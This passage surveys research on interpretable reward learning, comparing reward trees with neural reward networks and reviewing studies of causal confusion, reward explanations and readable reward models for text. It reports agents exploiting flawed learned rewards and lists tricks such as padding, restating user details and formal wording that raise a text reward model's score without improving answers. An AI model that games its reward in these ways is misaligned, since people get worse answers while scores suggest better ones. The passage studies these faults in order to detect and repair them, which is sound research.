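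Part of this trend is to be expected, because trees handle sudden penalties easily and smooth slopes badly. But the trend rests on only three tasks, which also differ in length, starting conditions and how badly a random policy does. From Chase to Land, the trees got slightly worse, with their median ratio rising from 0.040 to 0.050, and the gap narrowed only because the networks got worse by more.

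Follow also shows that the performance lost by using a tree is not the same as the performance lost by requiring a readable reward. A linear reward is also readable, and it might have lost nothing on this task, where the tree lost most. In practice, though, nobody knows beforehand whether a linear reward can capture what people want.

### Fewer, noisier and short-sighted labels

Bewley and colleagues also made the labels worse in several ways, repeating each setting five times. They used fewer labels or trajectories, added random errors, and made the oracle short-sighted by giving less weight to earlier steps of a flight. If each step counted 10% less than the one after it, the first step of a 20-step flight would have 14% of the weight of the last.

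Training on a quarter of the original data caused no major drop in performance for either trees or networks, and using more than 1,000 labels or 200 trajectories brought little improvement. Performance did not fall significantly until about 20% of the labels were wrong. Networks performed better in most settings, but the difference tended to shift in the trees' favour with less data or more label errors. The exception was how well each reward ranked a common set of flights when the labels contained random errors. Bewley and colleagues conclude that trees are at least as robust as networks and may be slightly more so.

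That result is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few hundred labels, but the errors were mild. The oracle's errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula with an added temperature β, which divides the difference between two returns. If β is 10, the oracle picks the worse flight 38% of the time when the returns differ by 5, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 50. Most mistakes therefore fall on pairs with nearly equal returns, where they do the least harm.

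People may make systematic mistakes, even on pairs that aren't close. If pilots consistently overlook engine thrust, for example, collecting more of their labels won't cancel the error. The short-sighted oracle is closer to this kind of bias, but it is only one example.

### What would settle the dispute

Programs produced all the aircraft labels, and each program's true reward depended on quantities that the 30 features already covered. Bewley and colleagues used programs because labels from pilots and other experts would have been expensive and hard to organise at that scale, and they left studies with real experts to future work. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), covers the aircraft evaluation and the earlier human labels on the four small tasks. It lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work, and there seems to be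 no later study with pilots.

A better test would collect labels from pilots and fit both trees and networks to those labels. There would be no true reward to calculate a regret ratio from, so other pilots would have to compare the resulting flights without knowing which reward produced each one. The networks should have access to the raw measurements as well as the 30 features, so that the test can show what is lost when the engineers' list leaves something out. New agents should also train for a long time on the frozen rewards, because faults in the small tasks sometimes took hundreds of episodes to emerge.

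The aircraft results describe trees of about 20 leaves, but a reader might prefer eight, or tolerate 50 if that removed most of the performance loss. Fitting trees of several fixed sizes to the same labels would show how much each extra leaf improves performance.

Wehner and colleagues would keep the network and explain it afterwards, and even a precise figure for the loss wouldn't fully settle whether a tree is better. A fair comparison would have one group of people read a tree and another study a network with the best available explanations, both fitted to the same flawed labels. Each group would correct the faults it found, and new agents would train on the repaired rewards. If the agents trained on the repaired trees did better, that would justify losing 4 to 12 points at the start.

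## Whether people find the faults when they read a reward

Losing 4 to 12 points of performance for a readable reward makes sense only if readers notice its faults. The fault researchers look for most often is causal confusion, as in the reward that relied on a dashboard light. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this fault in rewards learned from preferences. They studied neural networks, but a reader of any kind of reward would need to catch faults like the ones they found.

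### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

The main experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then generated trajectories of varying quality by making it choose random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. An oracle labelled every pair of trajectories without errors. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, or 52,326 pairs. They fitted a reward network to these labels, tested it on pairs from 60 other trajectories, and trained new policies on it for a million steps.

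| Task | Test preferences predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the worse policy than to the one trained on the true reward, so poor policy training doesn't explain these results. In Feeding, for example, the learned returns were 277 and 124, while the true returns were −27 and 129. By contrast, in HalfCheetah, the running robot that McKinney and colleagues also used, the reward learned from the largest dataset gave the better policy a higher return, so the fault there was in the policy training rather than the reward.

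More labels didn't reliably help. Increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher, where the true return got worse.

The policies failed in recognisable ways. The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast, because speed and reward were weakly correlated in the training data. The Feeding robot pushed the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the runs in the data had approached the mouth from the front, so the network had learned to reward movement in one direction rather than closeness to the mouth. The scratching robot made a similar mistake and also turned the last section of its arm in circles.

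The Feeding fault would be especially easy for a reader to miss. The position of the spoon relative to the mouth matters, so a list of the most important inputs would look correct even though the reward uses that input wrongly. A tree with the same fault might test whether the spoon has come far enough forward but not whether it has gone too far, and the reader would have to notice the missing test.

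### What made the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues call inputs that have no effect on the true reward distractor features. Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher were distractors, including the angles and speeds of the joints, and performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't seem to help, because the main error involved an input that the reward needed.

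Hiding a relevant input was also harmful. When the Feeding network had no information about the food, policies trained on its reward brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food. They succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had that information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the hidden input mattered only for learning the reward. No method of reading a reward can reveal an input that the reward never received, and a tree built without information about the food would look complete.

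In Itch Scratching, the network had all the low-level measurements it needed, such as the tool's position and force, but never learned what counted as a scratch. More data, larger networks, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to fix this. Performance improved drastically with the addition of a single input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. This supports Bewley and colleagues' decision to have engineers define the features for their trees.

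Label errors made the policies much worse while the test accuracy stayed high. One set of experiments used an oracle whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and fewer than 3% of its labels were wrong. Policies trained on one reward with a validation accuracy of 99.5% were worse than those trained on another with 98.5%.

This seems to conflict with the aircraft experiments, in which performance held up until about 20% of the labels were wrong. The difference may be due to data collection. Tien and colleagues collected all their trajectories in advance, whereas in the aircraft tasks new labels kept arriving for the agent's latest flights and could correct a reward that the agent had begun to exploit.

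The effect of network size was less clear than Bewley and colleagues suggested when they cited an earlier version of this study to support using small trees. Larger networks tended to do worse with little data but did steadily better in Feeding with the largest dataset.

### How far saliency maps and EPIC exposed the faults

Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency maps, as Michaud and colleagues had, but drew them for every step of a run. They added a second map showing how much each input varied during the run. In Reacher, the reward rose only slightly with the arm's speed, but the speed varied greatly.

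An invented example shows why both maps are necessary. Suppose the reward rises by 0.02 for each unit of speed and by 1 for each unit that the tip moves closer to the target. Suppose also that the arm can reach a speed of 100 and the tip is never more than 0.2 from the target. Spinning then earns up to 2 per step and reaching the target earns at most 0.2, although distance looks 50 times as important as speed by gradient alone.

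The Feeding map showed a nearly constant positive gradient for the spoon's position, whereas a correct reward's gradient would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth. The maps helped explain both failures, but Tien and colleagues made them from runs of policies that had already failed. The Reacher inputs covered such a wide range of speeds because the arm was already spinning. Someone who checked the reward before training would have seen a slight slope for speed and might reasonably have ignored it.

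EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards, gave different values depending on which steps were used to compute it. The table shows each learned reward's distance from the true reward, first on the kind of data used to learn the reward and then on steps from policy training.

| Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
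| Labels with errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the reward-learning data, EPIC gave a better score to the reward learned from faulty labels, even though that reward trained worse policies. It also gave the larger network a better score. Both comparisons reversed on the policy-training data. EPIC detected the hidden food on both datasets. It could therefore reveal missing information before policy training, but it revealed the other faults only after a policy had reached new states. Computing EPIC also required the true reward.

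Another of their measures doesn't need the true reward. They trained a classifier to tell steps in the reward-learning data from steps taken by the new policy, and used its output to estimate how far apart the two sets were. In Feeding, hiding the food raised this estimate from 4.7 to 45.7, but removing the distractors also raised it, to 7.0. A high value shows that the policy has moved away from the data, which is a good reason to recheck the reward, but it doesn't show that the reward is wrong.

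### A car that learned to stay in a corridor

With a reward tree, a person can read the actual rules. Bewley and Lecue read them to find out why the simulated car trained on the survey labels sometimes ignored its goal. The car starts in the middle of the map, facing right. The goal appears in a random place, and the four obstacles are fixed.

The top of the tree is sensible. The tree gives the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller positive reward for being within 5.84. Further away, it penalizes the car for moving more than about 1.7 units up or down the map from the starting line, which leaves the car a narrow corridor to the left and right. Inside the corridor, it rewards the car for facing more than about 120 degrees away from the goal.

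Bewley and Lecue traced the corridor to the recorded runs. Because the car always starts facing right, it reaches the goal more easily when the goal is also to the right. In most of the successful runs, the car therefore drove straight ahead and rarely left the corridor. Most of the time spent outside the corridor was in worse runs, so the averaging rule gave it a low reward.

They explain the reward for facing away similarly. In many successful runs, the car first turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle. In many failed runs, it drove directly at the goal, hit an obstacle and stayed stuck there for many steps. Facing the goal from far away was therefore a sign of a bad run. The tree could have captured the real problem by testing for contact with an obstacle, which was one of the car's features. Bewley and Lecue suggest that the people in the survey may not have penalised collisions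 consistently enough for the tree to use that feature.

The rules also explain the agent's behaviour. By episode 50 it had learned to avoid the two leaves that penalised leaving the corridor. This limited its exploration, and it mostly settled for moderate rewards inside the corridor. Visits to the goal leaf rose slowly, peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined.

This diagnosis is much more specific than anyone could get from a reward network. It identifies the faulty rules, the reason the data produced them and the behaviour that followed. It also points to a remedy, since Bewley and Lecue say the corridor rule wouldn't appear if the car started differently or the data were better balanced.

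They don't report refitting the tree on such data, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Its two parts are also slightly at odds. In one, successful cars mostly drive straight at a goal in front of them, while in the other they spend much of their time facing away from it. Both can be true if the direct runs were short and the detours long, which could be checked by counting steps. Bewley and Lecue couldn't explain another test on the goal's direction, and attribute it to chance.

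They also read the tree after the agents had failed. The tree explained a fault that was already visible in the car's behaviour, so the example doesn't show that a reader would have found the fault first.

### A leaf with one step in it

The tree that Bewley and colleagues examined for the Chase task was more successful. Agents trained on it flew about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The tree had 17 leaves and used all four features of the true reward in broadly the right way. It learned almost exactly where the altitude penalty starts, but it missed the ideal distance from the other jet, perhaps because the labels included too few comparisons to reveal it.

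The tree also contained features that the true reward didn't use. One rule penalised a growing distance between the jets. Bewley and colleagues describe the extra features as a sign of some causal confusion but say they may have helped, because a penalty for falling behind gives the agent early guidance. A reader who found this rule couldn't tell from the true reward alone whether it was a fault.

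To find other errors, Bewley and colleagues plotted the tree's reward against the true reward for every step of the 200 recorded flights. The correlation was 0.90, and most leaves matched well. But the reward for leaf 13 was too high. The leaf contained only one step, and its reward was based on the good return of the flight that step came from, the eighth-best in the data, even though the jets were more than 73 units apart at that step. In leaf 16, a few steps had a very low true reward, and they suggest that the leaf needed another split, perhaps on altitude.

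A reader without the true reward could have found only some of these problems. Counting the steps in each leaf would cast doubt on leaf 13, since one step out of 4,000 is very little evidence for a rule. The plot that showed the low values in leaf 16 required the true reward. On the ideal distance, a reader could see that the tree treats all short distances much alike, but would have to know what good pursuit looks like to say that this was wrong.

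The readers in both examples were the researchers who had built the trees, and they knew the true rewards. Their knowledge mattered even when a tree matched the true reward well. In one maze run, the leaf with the highest reward began at 7.95 across and 8.06 up, and Bewley and Lecue knew that this matched the food region almost exactly because they had placed the food's edges at 8 and 8. These examples show that a tree contains enough information for an expert to explain a known fault, but not how often someone else would find an unknown one.

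### What other readers understand

Studies with outside participants have mostly tested whether people understand a reward, not whether they can find its faults. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes a planned experiment to compare six ways of explaining a linear reward, in which each feature has one weight.

| Explanation | What the person sees |
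|---|---|
| Full reward | Every feature and its weight |
| Selected features | Only some of the features and their weights |
| Abstractions | Broader concepts that combine several features, with weights |
| Demonstrations | The best and worst trajectories under the reward |
| Policy summary | Clips from situations where the choice of action matters most |
| Decomposed reward | What each part of the reward contributes to the value of an action |

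Sanneman and Shah proposed four measures of understanding. Participants would describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. The planned tasks ranged from a simple grid to one in which participants would also have to monitor a second robot. They expected feature-based explanations to work better in simple tasks and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones.

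The study, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compared a broad range of explanation techniques. According to a later paper, one of its main findings was that hand-made abstractions balanced understanding against mental workload well compared with the other techniques. This is mildly encouraging for reward trees, because each leaf also groups many situations under one reward. But people chose the combinations of features that made up the study's abstractions, while an algorithm chooses a tree's leaves.

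The later paper, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, examines how much detail an explanation should contain. It groups situations automatically, by choosing groups Z that maximise

I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

Here X is the situation, Y is its reward and Z is its group. I(Y; Z) is the number of bits the group gives about the reward, and I(X; Z) is the number it gives about the situation, which the paper calls complexity. A larger β favours fewer, broader groups. A single group has a complexity of 0 bits, and eight groups of equal size have a complexity of 3 bits.

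The other important quantity is distortion, the average squared error in predicting the reward from the group. Take four squares with rewards of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Grouping the two good squares together and the two bad ones together gives a distortion of 0.06. Grouping 1 with −0.5 and 0.5 with −1 gives 0.56. Both explanations have a complexity of 1 bit, so the reader has to take in the same amount of information, but the second is almost useless for predicting the reward.

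### How much detail people can take in

Sanneman and colleagues tested these ideas in two online experiments. In the first, 51 people, 45 of whom were included in the analysis, saw heat maps of a 5 by 5 grid and tried to find the path with the highest reward. Each map divided the grid into one to eight regions. Some maps followed the true reward closely, while others had the same complexity but grouped squares by row or column. In one version of the task the reward faded with distance from a single square, and in the other it was random.

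The participants ranked features by importance, drew their best path, and answered the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental workload. The ranking score is the number of pairwise orderings shared by the participant's answer and the correct order, divided by the number of distinct pairwise orderings in the two combined. If the correct order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, both place A before B and A before C, but they disagree on B and C. They share two of four distinct orderings, so the score is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

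| Relationship (rank correlation) | Random rewards | Gradual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and path score | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 |

People understood the reward better when the map was more accurate, and they generally found more complex maps more work. The last correlation, 0.23, wasn't statistically significant, but the relationship was significant when the analysis combined both versions. The second experiment, with 47 people, used rewards that depended on colour. Distortion again predicted the ranking score, but this time it didn't predict how well people chose a path. Sanneman and colleagues note that the pictures in this experiment were more complicated.

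The colour result matters because a reader can know which features affect the reward without knowing how an agent will respond to them. In Feeding, a reader might correctly learn that the spoon's forward position earns reward and still not realise that the robot will push the spoon behind the person's head.

The experiments don't show when extra detail stops being worthwhile. Sanneman and colleagues suggest adjusting the detail to each person's needs and capacity. The aircraft trees had about 20 leaves, compared with eight regions in the experiments, and each leaf has several conditions to read. A smaller tree would be easier to read, but it could have low average distortion and still lose important rules. In the Chase data, only 30 of the 4,000 steps were in the leaf for flying too low. Merging that leaf with its neighbour would make the tree badly wrong on fewer than 1% of steps, but it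 would hide the main safety rule.

Two other user studies are relevant, although neither tested a learned reward. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. This is a reason not to rely on saliency maps alone, as people often do when they read a reward network.

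*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared decision trees, counterfactual explanations, explanations in ordinary language, explanations based on similar cases, and no explanation, when people worked with an agent. It emphasises the benefits of counterfactual explanations rather than those of trees. But it tested explanations of an agent's policy, and someone helping an agent with a task needs different information from someone checking which behaviour the agent's training rewards.

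None of these measures tests whether a person can catch a bad reward. In the grid experiment, the reward was correct by definition, and participants did well by learning it. Someone who understood that the car earns reward for facing away from its goal would get full marks for understanding without objecting to the rule. Understanding is probably necessary for finding faults, but a person also has to compare the reward with what it should be.

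### Whether a readable picture creates false confidence

A clear diagram may make people trust a reward more than they should. Michaud and colleagues worried about this for saliency maps, and it applies at least as much to trees, because a tree looks complete even when a rule is missing. The hidden CartPole fault and the missing ideal distance in Chase were both omissions of this kind.

People are also good at inventing reasons for rules. The corridor rule in the car's tree arose by accident from the starting position, but someone who knew only that the tree was for a self-driving car might think the rule was meant to keep the car in its lane. Users can't reassure themselves this way about a network they can't read, so they may test it more carefully.

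Experience with hand-written rewards supports the worry that people can read a reward and still miss its faults. Anyone with access to the code can read these rewards, but Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, cite research from 2023 which found that even experts often design them by trial and error. The results can still contain redundant terms, conflict with people's preferences or let agents exploit loopholes. The traffic reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired, "maximise average speed", is easy to read, but few people would guess from it that cars would block a slip road.

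Defenders of readable rewards can reply that people can at least dispute a rule they can see. Anyone who reads that the car earns reward for facing away from its goal can object to that rule, and with a reward tree they can look up the runs and labels behind it. A pilot who knows nothing about machine learning could ask why the Chase tree has no test for distances below 43.3. If the reward were a network instead, the same people could say only that the agent behaves strangely.

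This reply is convincing for obviously wrong rules, but much less so for missing rules and for wrong rules that sound reasonable. Readers could guard against both by deciding what to look for before they see the tree. Shi and Knox describe a procedure for designing rewards that would also prepare people to read them. The designer lists the goals of a task, asks why each one matters until only basic objectives remain, and finds a way to measure each objective. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both reduce to saving time. A reader with a list of these objectives could check whether the tree has a rule for each one and ask for a reason whenever a rule matches none.

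Their method for fitting weights also suggests a way to resolve disputes. It builds pairs of hypothetical trajectories instead of taking them from recorded runs. To check the corridor rule, someone could show people two drives that both reach the goal, one inside the corridor and one outside, and ask which is better. If people have no preference, the rule is an accident of the data. This check helps only if someone already doubts the rule.

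Reading a reward can give people false confidence, so nobody should treat readability as evidence of safety. But people can also become overconfident after watching an agent behave well, so this isn't a good reason to prefer an unreadable reward. The important questions are whether people who read a reward make better judgements than people who don't, and how sure they are when they are wrong.

### An experiment that would decide

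A direct test would give people rewards with planted faults without telling them the true reward. Each participant would read a plain description of the task, such as "drive to the goal without hitting anything", and then judge whether a reward suited it. One group would read reward trees. Others would study reward networks with saliency maps and altered inputs, or watch videos of agents trained on the same rewards. Everyone would have the same amount of time.

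The faults should resemble those that occur naturally. The experimenters could produce a corridor rule by always starting the car in the same direction, or a missing limit by using runs that approach from only one side. They could also remove a relevant feature or add a leaf based on a single step. This would show whether people notice missing rules as often as wrong ones.

About half of the rewards should be sound, because a reader could catch every faulty reward by rejecting all of them. Suppose readers reject 80% of the faulty rewards but also 60% of the sound ones. With equal numbers of each, only 57% of the rejected rewards would be faulty, compared with 50% if readers guessed. Participants should also name the fault and state how confident they are. If tree readers who missed a fault were more confident than video watchers who missed it, that would directly support the false-confidence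 objection.

Watching the agent is a demanding comparison because the spinning arm, the spoon behind someone's head and the car's failure were all visible in the agents' behaviour. To test reading fairly, the experimenters should plant some faults that stay hidden in the training environment and appear only when conditions change, as in CartPole. They could then train new agents under the changed conditions and check which group had predicted the failures.

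## Whether these methods carry over to reward models for text

A reward tree for a car or an aircraft can test quantities such as speed and distance, but a reward model for text has no such measurements. It receives a prompt and a response as strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually outputs one number for the finished response. Developers train the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses, to produce responses with high scores.

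### One score per response

Writing a response is still a sequence of steps, one per token, with a reward of 0 for every token except the last. Potential shaping could move reward from one token to another, but without a discount it would change the total for every response to a given prompt by the same amount. The reward model outputs only the total, so reward preprocessing can adjust only one number per prompt, the amount added to every response's total.

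Preference labels don't determine a constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt, because people compare two responses to the same prompt. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored one-word answers to the same question with ten public reward models. One model's average score was −30.4 and another's was 16.6, but this difference doesn't affect which answer each model scores highest. Subtracting each model's average would remove the difference without explaining why one response beats another. Shaping would matter more for process reward models, which score each step of reasoning, but nobody seems to have preprocessed one.

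### Named attributes instead of measurements

Researchers give text rewards a readable structure by replacing physical features with named attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, which uses 19 such attributes. They froze an ordinary reward model built on the language model Llama-3 8B and fitted a linear layer that turns its internal representation of a response into 19 ratings. Their training data came from eight datasets that rate responses on separate attributes. Such ratings hold more information than preference labels, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

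A second, smaller network called the gate takes only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum

R = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉

In an invented example with two attributes, response A scores 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for safety, while response B scores 0.8 and 0.3. For a maths problem, the gate might put 0.9 of the weight on correctness and 0.1 on safety, so B scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.63. For a question about dangerous chemicals, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, so A scores higher, 0.84 to 0.40. A reader can see the ratings and weights behind any score, but not why the gate produced those weights.

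The prime in r′ marks a correction for length. Most of the attributes were highly correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity

They chose each λᵢ to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. This repair is easy because verbosity has its own rating. But a policy in training may write responses unlike those in the reference dataset, and the correlation could return.

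### Trees over attribute scores

The blog post *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees* (Li, 2025) uses a small tree instead of a gate. The first experiments used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each pair of responses, the tree tests the differences between their ratings and outputs the probability that the first is better. The tree is three levels deep, so it has at most eight leaves.

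Li fitted separate trees to the preferences of people and of various language models. The trees for people and for OpenAI's GPT-4o both tested helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B tested verbosity first. Anyone can see this fault by reading the tree, although it was in a language model acting as a judge rather than in a trained reward model.

Li built a reward model by adding a linear layer to an existing reward network to predict the five ratings, then fitting a tree to the differences between the predicted ratings. The table shows results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. ArmoRM's score is averaged differently from the other two, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

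| Readable reward model | Original network | With readable structure |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 83.6 | 89.0 |
| Tree, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Tree, 27 billion parameters | 94.3 | 95.4 |

In the aircraft tasks, trees lost 4 to 12 percentage points more than networks, while the readable reward models for text score higher. But the text scores measure accuracy on fixed pairs, not how well a policy trained on these rewards performs. The readable models also learned from attribute ratings and preferences that the researchers added. Neither project gave this extra data to an ordinary reward network, so that data may explain the gains.

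Li's tree also isn't a reward function in the usual sense, because it compares two responses instead of giving each one a number. It may be impossible to find numbers that match its choices. The larger version begins by testing for differences in helpfulness of about 0.03. Suppose a simpler tree picks the more helpful response if the difference is over 0.03, and the more correct one otherwise. If responses A, B and C have helpfulness scores of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, and A is the most correct and C the least, the tree picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of numbers can match those choices, because A's would have to be higher than C's and also lower.

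| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3 |
| B | 3.02 | 2 |
| C | 3.04 | 1 |

The tree picks A over B and B over C, because the responses in each pair are nearly equally helpful, but it picks C over A, and no three scores can reproduce this cycle. A developer could score each response by its average probability of beating a fixed set of others, but a reader would then have to follow many paths through the tree to explain one score.

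### Choosing which attribute labels to buy

Labeling attributes is expensive, since ten attributes and 10,000 pairs of responses would require 100,000 labels. The workshop paper *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose the most useful labels. Its reward model is a concept bottleneck, which first predicts named concepts and then calculates its output from those predictions. The model has ten concepts and, like ArmoRM, weights that depend on the prompt. Each label records which of two responses is better on one concept.

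The best of their selection rules picks the label with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

H is the entropy of a yes/no prediction, a measure of its uncertainty in bits. The averages are taken over plausible versions of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.) Suppose the label records whether response A is more honest than response B. If every version of the model gives a probability of 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. The pair is probably just hard to judge. If half the versions give 90% and half give 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the label would show which versions are wrong.

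On UltraFeedback, a large public set of prompts and responses, this rule improved the concept predictions faster than random selection did. The more accurate concepts made the reward easier to interpret, but accuracy on preferences was about the same under every rule. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels in place of people, so "honesty" in this model means what GPT-4o labels as honest.

### Whether an attribute score is readable

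Only the last step of an attribute-based reward is readable, because nobody can read the network underneath it. The name "correctness" describes what researchers trained the network to predict, but the network may respond to confident wording instead. The cleaning robot's one-test tree has the same problem. A tree that starts with helpfulness is especially uninformative, because "more helpful" means nearly the same as "better". People also rated responses in whole numbers, so a reader couldn't check a difference of 0.03 by looking at two responses.

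Laguna and colleagues make related criticisms of ArmoRM. They say that some of its attributes repeat each other, that its underlying network had already trained on the same preference data, and that nobody evaluated the attributes separately. Their own experiments suggest that the earlier training matters, because adding concept labels didn't improve performance when they used language models that had probably seen UltraFeedback during training. They therefore used Llama-2 7B, which came out before UltraFeedback.

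More specific attributes would be easier to check. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* finds them in the data instead of starting from a designer's list. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the numerical representation of a text into separate features, and selects the features that best predict preferences. In six widely used datasets, five to ten plain descriptions, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", accounted for much of the preference signal. A reader can see whether a response has headers and consider whether headers should affect the reward.

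### Measuring each part of the network

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides software for examining the inside of a reward model. As a language model processes text, each layer adds its output to a long list of numbers, h. A reward model's last step multiplies h by a fixed list of weights, w, and adds a constant:

r = w·h + b

Because h is a sum, the reward splits exactly into contributions, called attributions, from the parts of the network. The models in the study have 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, which makes 64 parts.

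Attribution has a similar weakness to saliency maps. Suppose block 1 adds 1 to the reward, and block 2 adds five times block 1's output. Their attributions are 1 and 5, but removing block 1 lowers the reward by 6, because block 2 then adds nothing either.

Nadaf used activation patching to measure how a block's output affects the reward. This means running the network on the better of two responses, replacing one block's output with its output for the worse response, and recording how much the reward changes. If attribution predicted these changes well, the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the changes would be close to 1.

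| Preference pair | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

On the helpfulness pair, the last three MLP blocks of the Skywork model had the largest attributions, up to 5.60, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP block changed the reward by 30.31. Nadaf suggests that other paths through the network compensate when a late block changes. This can't fully explain the result for the last block, since almost nothing comes after it. The last block may instead add similar amounts for both responses, in which case swapping its outputs would change little.

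Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. Patching all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about ten seconds for attribution. The results show that attribution can be badly misleading, but not how often.

Two other results from the same software show how hard these measurements are to interpret. Of six concepts, agreement was most closely aligned with the Skywork model's reward, which could mean that the model rewards agreeing with the user. But when Nadaf compared sycophantic responses with others, the model strongly penalised the sycophantic ones. That test used only two pairs, so it doesn't settle whether the model rewards agreement.

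### Explanations trained on altered responses

*RewardExplainer* tests a reward model from the outside by altering responses, as Michaud and colleagues altered grids. A language model called the explainer receives a prompt and two responses and suggests a trait that might have made one score higher, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". A second language model tests this guess by adding the trait to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

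The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o. It then trains on its own guesses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Guesses that pass both tests are preferred over those that don't. After training, the explainer can write explanations for new pairs without running the tests.

The table shows how often explanations passed both tests, using 300 new pairs and three explanations for each. The ranges cover three language models used as explainers. The baseline in the first column picks attributes from a fixed list.

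| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | *RewardExplainer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2 | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

Training on the reward model's own scores clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. The rewriting may cause some of the failures. For example, splitting an answer into steps usually also makes it longer, so the score may change because of the length rather than the steps.

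The method also found faults that a fixed list would probably miss. In RM-Mistral, it identified six ways to raise an answer's score without improving the answer, including padding, restating the user's details and adding a precise-sounding range of uncertainty. One example replaced "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with the more formal "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%".

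The researchers repaired the reward models by adding these tricks to the worse response in human preference pairs and training the models to keep preferring the better one. RM-Mistral's score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the tricks account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained. They account for 3.1 of 7.6 points for FsfairX and 0.4 of 1.0 for Skywork-V2. The evaluation used benchmarks of existing responses, so it doesn't show whether the repaired reward models would train better policies.

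### Scoring every one-word answer

An explainer can reveal a fault only if the fault affects the responses it is run on. Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer rather than a sample. They then ranked each model's entire vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. This is the closest equivalent in text to drawing the reward for every square of a grid.

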